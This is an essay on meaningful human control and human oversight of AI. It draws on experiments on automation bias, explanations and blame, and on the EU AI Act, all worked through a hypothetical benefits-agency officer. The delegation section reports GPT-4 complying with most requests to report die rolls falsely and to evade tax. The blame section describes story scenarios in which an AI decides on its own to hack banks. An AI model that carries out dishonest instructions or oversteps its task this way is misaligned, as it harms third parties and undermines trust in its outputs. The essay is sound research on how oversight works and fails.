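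Tracking does not require understanding, so an opaque system could satisfy it. In practice, though, some understanding of a system helps to establish that it satisfies tracking. Someone who knew that the wolf classifier relied on snow would know which photographs to test it on, whereas someone who didn't might test thousands and never try a husky in snow.

The case of the unlawful attack also shows that meaningful human control does not make a system's conduct good. Suppose the legislature abolished the exception for people in hospital, and the agency built software that reliably stopped their payments. Officials would understand the policy, the software would carry it out as they wished, and they would know they were accountable for it. The claimant would still have no income, even though it would be easy to say who was responsible.

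Strictly speaking, meeting the tracking and tracing conditions does not guarantee meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose them as necessary conditions, though they treat the unlawful commander as having control because she meets both. An agency that meets both has ruled out two reasons for denying that it is in control, but it would need a further argument to show that there are no others.

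### Whose reasons, and which kind

The tracking condition refers to the "relevant" human reasons without specifying whose they are. A system can be under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons of designers, legislators or others in the chain, even where these conflict with what the user wants. Kozlovski gives the example of a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match and does not mind if the car ignores a stop sign that other drivers often overlook. The car should take her home but also obey the traffic laws.

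Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering such reasons on a scale from proximal to distal, which Calvert (2025) describes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Proximal reasons are close to the system's behaviour and concern how it carries out a strategy, while distal reasons are further away and concern why it has that strategy. For example, a driver's intention to change lanes is proximal, and society's interest in safe roads is distal. Calvert and colleagues have since turned the idea into a model that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control over it. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons because it considers only the operator, although many other people influence what a weapon does.

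At the benefits agency, the officer's proximal reason for approving a recommendation may be that she wants to finish the file. Her managers want her to get through 160 files a day. The legislature's distal reason for having the system is to support people who qualify and nobody else. Software that helps her work fast responds well to her reasons and her managers', but may respond badly to the legislature's. Placing these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal shows the conflict but does not determine which should take priority.

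In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that people have also been unclear about what kind of reasons a system should track. Most people who use the framework have had something like motivating reasons in mind. He argues that the system must track normative reasons, the ones that really count for or against an action, and that designing it to track the wrong kind is morally problematic.

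Either choice creates a problem in the case of the unlawful attack. If only the commander's motives matter, she has meaningful control, but so does an agency that faithfully carries out a cruel policy. If the weapon has to respond to the reasons that really count, which include the laws of war, it fails the tracking condition, and the commander lacks meaningful control of a weapon that did exactly what she wanted. Since she is plainly to blame for the attack, people could then be responsible without meaningful control, even though the framework was meant to describe the control that responsibility requires.

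Veluwenkamp also asks whether the relevant reasons are the same for everyone. A father has a reason to feed his own child that a stranger does not have, which philosophers call an agent-relative reason. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think all reasons are agent-neutral, so that everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome. If they are right, a system that responds to one person's normative reasons responds to everybody's, and tracking cannot help identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that anyone who uses tracking for this purpose has to reject agent-neutral theories. This is a serious drawback for a set of design requirements, which engineers and officials ought to be able to accept whatever moral theory they hold.

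### When reasons do not settle the matter

The conditionals in the tracking condition assume that reasons either support an action or do not. Kozlovski objects that weighing reasons against each other does not always produce a single best course of action. He calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that it makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve.

Suppose the officer has real doubts about a claim and cannot resolve them today. If she stops the payments, a claimant who may well qualify could miss her rent. If she lets them continue, the claimant may have to repay months of money she has already spent. The two options need not be exactly equal. If they were, any small extra consideration would decide between them, but learning that the sum at stake is five euros higher would not settle anything. The officer could reasonably choose either option, and her choice might depend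 on which kind of harm she thinks an agency should try hardest to avoid.

It is hard to say what tracking requires in such a case. Software could always recommend stopping the payments, or always recommend continuing them, without going against the balance of reasons. Yet the choice affects many people, and a developer may have made it by picking a default setting without thinking about rent or repayments.

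The tracing condition has a related problem. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility for a decision: being open to blame for it, being able to explain it, and attributability, which concerns whether the decision reflects the person's own values. When reasons do not dictate an answer, the decision reveals more than usual about the values of the person who makes it. An officer who follows the default may satisfy the tracing condition, because she understands the software's capabilities and accepts that others can blame her, even though the values behind the decision are not hers. Zeiser's suggestion of letting people see and adjust such trade-offs would help, provided the agency identified these cases as ones that call for a human choice.

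### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to implement. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make them more practical. A group that included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions, sorted the ideas into themes, and applied the results to automated cars and a system that scores video interviews with job applicants. They arrived at four properties.

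One is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify where a system *ought* to operate. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but it ought to be used on nails. The benefits software needs only the missed letter and the address, so it can score a claimant who is in hospital, but the agency might decide that it ought not to.

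Another property is that the people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation. In the software, "missed letter" might mean only that the agency has recorded no reply. An officer who reads it as a refusal to cooperate has a different idea of the claimant, so the decision can go wrong even if neither she nor the software has made an error.

They also call for explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. The agency could record who set the threshold for suspicion, who approved its use and who signed each decision. Such links are harder to maintain when an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps without approval for each one, acts on instructions someone gave it in advance.

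The remaining property, that responsibility should match ability and authority, adds a requirement that the tracing condition lacks. A junior analyst who understood the software's faults and expected people to blame her could satisfy that condition even if nobody at the agency had to listen to her.

These properties help designers ask better questions, but they came from discussion and worked examples, not trials, so there is no evidence yet that systems with all four produce fewer wrongful decisions or clearer responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard part of the problem as psychological. They argue that before anyone relies on a driver to take over from an automated car, researchers need to find out in what circumstances drivers are able and motivated to do so.

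## What experiments show about people who oversee AI

People's ability and motivation to step in need testing outside driving too. An officer who understands the benefits system and is allowed to override it could still approve its mistakes because she trusts it too much. Researchers call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to overlook a problem that a system did not flag, or to follow wrong advice. The officer sees only claimants whom the system has flagged, so her risk is following wrong advice.

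Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers, the people assigned to monitor a system and intervene, to remain aware of this bias. The EU has postponed Article 14, along with other rules, to December 2027.

Awareness may not be enough, though. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or twelve and a half minutes per case, about four times as long as the officer had. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.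 For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

No group in this trial worked without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same problem. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The loss of good advice can hardly explain all of such large drops. But 12 of the last 40 suggestions were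 wrong, a much higher error rate than the 2% imagined for the benefits system.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. But the physicians and radiologists were experts and still showed the bias, so expertise probably reduces it without removing it.

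People can also trust a system too little. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of "algorithm aversion" found people overriding algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate than they were, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. An officer with this habit would catch more of the system's mistakes but would also keep paying people who do not qualify. Her oversight should be judged by whether she follows good recommendations more often than bad ones.

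By that measure, the professionals in a European Commission experiment did badly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 people who work in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. Both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases. Interviews and workshops suggested that this was partly because professionals often put their company's interests before fairness, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). Another reason is that a single recommendation may give no sign that the system is biased, as with Herbert's rejection of April.

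A biased AI may influence people even when they distrust it. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which people who rated a severely biased AI as poor still shifted their choices towards its recommendations, in some conditions by nearly 50 percentage points.

### Explanations and the errors people accept

An explanation could help the officer tell good recommendations from bad ones, or it could make all of them more convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant read 20 short profiles and judged, for example, whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 70% of the time. Most participants also saw a written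 explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But participants who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than those who saw only the predictions, and much of the increase seems to have come from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had not planned that last analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy.

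*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar problem among people new to AI. Participants answered a question, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. When the suggestion came with a written explanation, people new to AI switched 76.7% of the time if it would have corrected their mistake and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. Experienced users were better at telling the two apart, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, but they rejected almost half of the suggestions that would have helped them. These results agree with a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

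Explanations helped more in an experiment with 101 American radiologists by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who received the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the plain diagnosis.

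Spitzer and colleagues think that GPT-4's step-by-step arguments helped radiologists recognise its mistakes. Their figures support this in comparison with the ranked list, but not with the plain diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step argument gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the plain diagnosis and 63% to 80% for those who saw the ranked list. Part of the advantage of the step-by-step arguments came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it argued step by step and in 15 when it did not. In the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step argument had no significant effect.

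An explanation may do less harm if it points people to evidence they can check. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations quoted relevant parts of the sources and described how they supported the AI's verdict or how certain it was. Participants who read them followed wrong advice about as often as participants who got no explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, the researchers had expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to help people judge when to disagree, but found no such effect. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations as helpful, so an agency should not rely on officers' opinions to judge whether its explanations work.

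A warning that a particular recommendation may be wrong seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating beside each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

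The traffic light shows a physician where to look without explaining anything. If it marked 20 of the officer's 160 cases red, she could spend ten minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the rest. The light would probably work less well in an agency than in the trial, where the researchers planted the errors, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. Models that learned from similar data may make some of the same mistakes, and the light would be green for those cases.

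A person overseeing an AI system may not make it more accurate. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for physicians with AI over AI alone. These results are averages, and some teams do better.

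### Feeling responsible and being responsible

The officer could be to blame for a wrongful decision and feel no guilt, or feel guilty about an error that nobody could have found. Other people could blame her in either case. Psychologists measure such feelings and judgements with questionnaires. The answers do not settle what responsibility requires, because most participants could be wrong about it, though philosophers give some weight to widely shared judgements. The experiments are more useful for finding out whether a way of working gives people knowledge and control, and whether their sense of responsibility matches the knowledge and control they have.

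In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how much choice an overseer has. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one selectable, depending on the group. In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a bad outcome to judge.

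Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They were also less inclined to think that they had caused the crash, understood it, or could have foreseen or prevented it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between participants with two, four and six actions. People therefore seem to feel about as responsible with two options as with six, although Faas and colleagues chose a sample size suited to medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one.

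The paper is inconsistent about whether the restriction changed how responsible participants held the AI. Its abstract reports that judgements about the responsibility of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. The results section reports the same for the developer, but a significant difference for the AI between the groups with one and six actions. It reports that the one-action group's judgements varied more, which does not show whether these participants held the AI more or less responsible.

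The participants with one action also made the fastest and most accurate decisions in the first nine situations, which is unsurprising because the only action they could select was the correct one. Participants with two actions, however, were not significantly more accurate than those with six. Faas and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and the overseer's responsibility, but their simulated AI never removed the correct action. If a real AI did, an overseer with one action could avoid the mistake only by rejecting that action, and participants rejected all actions in less than 2% of decisions.

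In the tenth situation, participants with six actions felt more responsible for the drone's crash than participants with one, although neither group could have prevented it. Those with six were not necessarily mistaken, since Jones in the Frankfurt case was responsible for Smith's death even though he could not have prevented it. But Jones meant to kill, whereas these participants were trying to avoid a crash and had every reason to think that one of the actions would work. They may have been responsible for their choice without deserving any blame for the result.

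The officer can approve or override, like the participants who had two actions, so she may well feel responsible for what she approves. She could feel responsible even if three minutes are too short for her to use the override well. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices", which only look like control. Whether anyone could fairly blame her for a pseudo-choice is a separate question. The participants had little or no experience of such work and knew that no real drone would crash, so an officer who has approved thousands of recommendations might feel differently.

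### Cheating through a machine

People who understand and control a system may still use it to do wrong, and some ways of giving instructions seem to make that easier. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments in four main studies. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

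In the first two studies, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data for the program to learn from, or setting a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

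| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| Through a program, with a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Through a program, with example data | about 50% |
| Through a program, with a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Study 1 had 597 participants, and those in the program groups had to delegate. The 801 participants in Study 2 could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Those who delegated were honest at nearly the same rates in both studies. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program.

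The percentages are not entirely comparable. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, close to the actual result. But only about 14% would then have chosen maximum profit, and the Max Planck Institute reports that between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. It is less certain that they would hold when more than 25 cents is at stake.

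These participants kept control of the result because they chose the instruction, and they had a fair idea of what it would do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group how the program would behave after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were accurate. Most of the cheats therefore couldn't plead ignorance or lack of control. Delegation seems to have weakened their motivation to behave well, which is closer to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap. The benefits agency's managers could do something similar by asking a vendor to maximise savings. None of them would have to write a rule that stops payments to people in hospital, even if they expected the software to do so.

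In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for machines and for people, and about a quarter asked for some dishonesty. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. In the fourth study, which involved evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and people to declare 85.0%.

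The larger difference was in how often people and language models obeyed. According to the Max Planck Institute, human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax study the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans often refused even though they lost money by refusing. The language models were much more honest when the instructions ended by explicitly forbidding false reports, and newer models may behave differently. Still, an agency that replaces its officers with software may lose people who would have refused an improper order.

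### Whom observers blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when her teammate is an AI than when her teammate is human. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI.

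The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human, although people usually prefer to shift blame to others. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that AI has less autonomy, so the human must have had the discretion. They did not preregister the studies, and all four concerned imaginary bank loans. If the effect holds in a benefits agency, the public would tend to hold the officer responsible before knowing whether she had any real chance of finding the error.

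Observers also pay attention to who carries out the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes stories in which one party, a human or an AI, tells the other to make money, and the other decides on its own to hack banks. Participants assigned more blame to whichever party did the hacking. The officer is exposed to blame here too, because the payments stop when she approves the recommendation.

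In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the blame they give an AI when the law does not allow an AI to be blamed. In their experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, each judging two of four cases of unintended harm involving generative AI. In one case, a voice-cloning scam succeeded partly because the victim did not verify a fake kidnapping. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

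When jurors divided the fault again without the AI on the list, the deployer did not always take on all of the AI's share. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Some of the shift may also have come from jurors changing their minds for other reasons. The experiment could not rule this out because no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still on the list.

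A victim can lose a lot of money when some of the blame shifts to her. Under the rule of comparative negligence, someone who bears 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss can still recover $99,000, but under the stricter rule of contributory negligence she recovers nothing. If the claimant could sue under the stricter rule and a jury found her 1% at fault for missing the agency's letter, she would get no compensation.

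## Why understanding and control may not be enough

Blame from jurors and bystanders does not make the officer blameworthy. The fact that she understood the system and could have overridden it makes her blameworthy only if understanding and control are sufficient for responsibility. One way to test whether they are sufficient is to imagine officers who have both and ask whether it would be fair to blame them.

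Suppose the benefits officer is well trained. She knows which records the system uses, that it has no information about hospital stays, and that it makes mistakes with seasonal workers. Her screen shows the main reasons for each recommendation, and she can override it. Her job can still go wrong in other ways.

### An officer without enough time

The officer has 480 minutes for 160 recommendations. Suppose that a proper check, which includes phoning the claimant, takes 20 minutes and always reveals any mistake. She can then check 24 files, or 15% of them, and has no time left to open the other 136. If eight of the recommendations are wrong and she picks files at random, she will find 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 mistakes on average. On about one day in four she will find none. Checking every file would take 3,200 minutes, so the agency would need seven officers instead of one.

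Her understanding of the system helps her choose which files to check. If six of the eight mistakes are among the 24 seasonal workers in the pile, she can find all six by checking those files. But two people who qualify will still lose their income, and the claimant may be one of them.

If we look only at the claimant's file, the officer seems to meet both conditions. She knew that the recommendation might be wrong, and she could have spent 20 minutes on it and overridden it. The same is true of each of the other files, but she could not have spent 20 minutes on every one. She is like a lifeguard who can reach any one of eight drowning swimmers, but not all eight. Anyone who applies the two conditions one file at a time will hold her responsible for every mistake, even though she could have avoided some of them only by neglecting other claimants.

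She is not to blame for the claimant's loss if she chose her 24 files sensibly and told her managers about the problem. She is still answerable, because the claimant can fairly ask why she approved a file she had not read, and she can explain how she chose which ones to read. She would be to blame if she had picked the shortest files or signed a statement that she had checked them all. If she had ten minutes for all 160 files, less than four seconds each, she would be neither blameworthy nor answerable for a particular mistake. The claimant would have to question whoever set the pace.

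The managers may be answerable even if they acted in good faith. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who set an AI agent to work are answerable for what it does, whether or not they are at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The same reasoning applies to managers who could have hired six more officers.

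### An officer who pays for overriding

Now suppose the officer has 20 minutes for each file and discovers that the claimant qualifies, but her managers punish overrides. They might require a 10-minute written report for each override or dismiss anyone who overrides too often.

Such pressure is easy to overlook. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists common wrong assumptions about oversight, including the belief that overseers have the authority to decide. Overseers may be afraid to override a system, particularly because it may later prove right. The officer also risks more by wrongly continuing someone's payments than by wrongly stopping them, because an audit may trace the cost to her, whereas a person who wrongly loses income may never appeal.

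This officer knows whom she is harming and can prevent it. Aristotle would call her approval voluntary, like the decision to throw cargo overboard in a storm. If she approves just to avoid writing a report, she is plainly to blame. If she would lose her job by refusing and has children to support, most people would blame her less, and some would not blame her at all. Yet in both cases she understands the system equally well and has the same ability to override it. The difference in blame depends on how much we can reasonably expect her to sacrifice for the claimant.

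She is answerable either way. If she says "I would have lost my job", that is a real answer, and it gives the claimant a reason to demand an explanation from the managers too.

### An officer with only bad options

In another version, the officer has plenty of time and nobody punishes her. The claimant lives with her brother, who controls the bank account and keeps most of her money. If the officer stops the payments, the claimant loses the little she has for food, but if they continue, her brother will keep taking most of them. A social worker could resolve this, but not before next month.

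The officer knows all this, whereas the participants in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment did not know that every action in the last video led to a crash. She can choose which of the two harms occurs, but she cannot prevent both. If she compares them carefully and chooses the lesser, she is answerable to the claimant for her choice but not to blame for it. If she doesn't care and picks whichever takes fewer clicks, she is to blame, even if she happens to pick the lesser harm.

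This case does not refute the view that understanding and control are enough for responsibility, because the officer who chooses the lesser harm is responsible for a choice she can defend.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more detailed account of what an overseer needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

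- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and how to reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what her role requires.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, whatever her intentions. Causal power and self-control make up the control condition, so they accept that understanding and control are sufficient for responsibility, but deny that they are sufficient for effective oversight. In one of their examples, a racist oversees a university's admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He is fully responsible for what he does, but he makes the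 system worse.

The officer without enough time lacks epistemic access to the 136 files she cannot open. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that reduce epistemic access, and say that in extreme cases it can also remove causal power. They suggest, among other remedies, a tool that preselects the outputs that need review. The officer with only bad options lacks causal power over the risk, since nothing she can do would avert it.

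Oversight can also fail through a lack of self-control, as when the officer's mind begins to wander around the 140th file. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and some autonomy. It adds that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

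The officer who is penalized for overriding fits the four conditions less well. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work, from real options that are merely unattractive. Overriding is a real option for her, so she has causal power. She also knows that the claimant qualifies, and she is able to decide to override. By their definition she is morally responsible, but she lacks fitting intentions.

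Sterz and colleagues recognise that an employer can cause this, and mention that overseers who must file a report after each override may hold back if they expect to have no good explanation. But under their definition, the employer's pressure counts only as an influence on the officer's intentions, and the verdict is the same whether she risks a ten-minute report or her job. The definition also does not distinguish blame from answerability, so it cannot capture the natural judgement that an officer who fears dismissal owes the claimant an explanation but deserves little blame. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since this varies with the context.

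### Moral crumple zones

Such an officer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the reputation of its makers.

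One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Even so, much of the blame fell on the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally flew the plane there.

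Elish's concept concerns misplaced blame, so applying it requires a view about who was responsible. The officer without enough time would be a clear example if the agency dismissed her over the claimant's loss. The officer who approved a wrongful decision to avoid a ten-minute report would not be one, because she deserves the blame.

### The death in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg is a harder case. It hit her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was in principle ready to take over if the software failed.

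The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path properly. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake at once, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

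According to the investigators, the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But they also cited Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It could have checked recordings of its drivers but rarely did.

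In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was in a better position than the operators at Three Mile Island. The brakes worked, she knew her job was to watch the road, and she probably had enough time to react. She therefore seems to have had enough understanding and control to deserve some blame. But people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and Uber could have planned for this. Looking at a phone is worse than daydreaming, but a second person in the car might have told her to put it away.

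Someone in a moral crumple zone can therefore have done wrong and still bear more than her share of the blame, as Vasquez arguably did when she was the only person to face criminal charges. Her understanding and control help to show that she deserves some blame, but they do not determine how much Uber deserves.

### Oversight that makes a bad system look acceptable

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can themselves do harm. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), these policies often assume that people can do things they cannot do reliably, according to the evidence. The policies may then reassure the public about flawed systems that agencies should not be using.

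The benefits agency could easily have this problem. Its software makes eight mistakes in 160 recommendations, an error rate of 5%. An officer who checks 24 of the files at random reduces the rate of wrongful decisions only to 4.25%, but the agency can now announce that a trained person approves every decision, and critics may find it harder to argue that the software is unfit for use.

In 2020, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even a perfect understanding of the algorithm would therefore not have enabled its members to help the students.

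Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it is suitable for the task and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow its use. The agency could not rely on the officer's presence as a safeguard until it had measured how many mistakes officers find.

People do sometimes notice an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers who used software to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism of oversight but warn against rejecting oversight altogether before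 anyone has defined what makes it effective. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with that position. Some overseers would meet this demand, but an officer with three minutes per file probably would not.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires more than understanding and the ability to override. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the overseer can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

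Authority and support are important additions. An officer who loses her job for overriding the system arguably lacks the authority the law requires, and one with three minutes per file arguably lacks the support. But neither article mentions time per case or protection from reprisals. Under Article 26, these duties also leave the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The agency might argue that this freedom covers workload, though that would make "necessary support" rather empty.

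Article 26 also gives the agency duties that do not depend on the officer. The agency must monitor how the system performs, tell people that it is using the system to help make decisions about them, and suspend the system if the agency has reason to think that using it as instructed poses certain serious risks. If eight claimants a day wrongly lose their income, whoever is responsible for monitoring the system should be able to notice the pattern, even if no officer could have found every mistake.

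Sterz and colleagues find gaps in Article 14. It does not mention understanding the system's input, which can matter as much as understanding its output. It also does not cover exhaustion, poor motivation or any bias except automation bias. The law includes almost nothing about intentions, although the prospect of heavy penalties gives organisations a reason to comply.

Neither article applies to benefits systems until 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that deployers have the same deadlines as providers.

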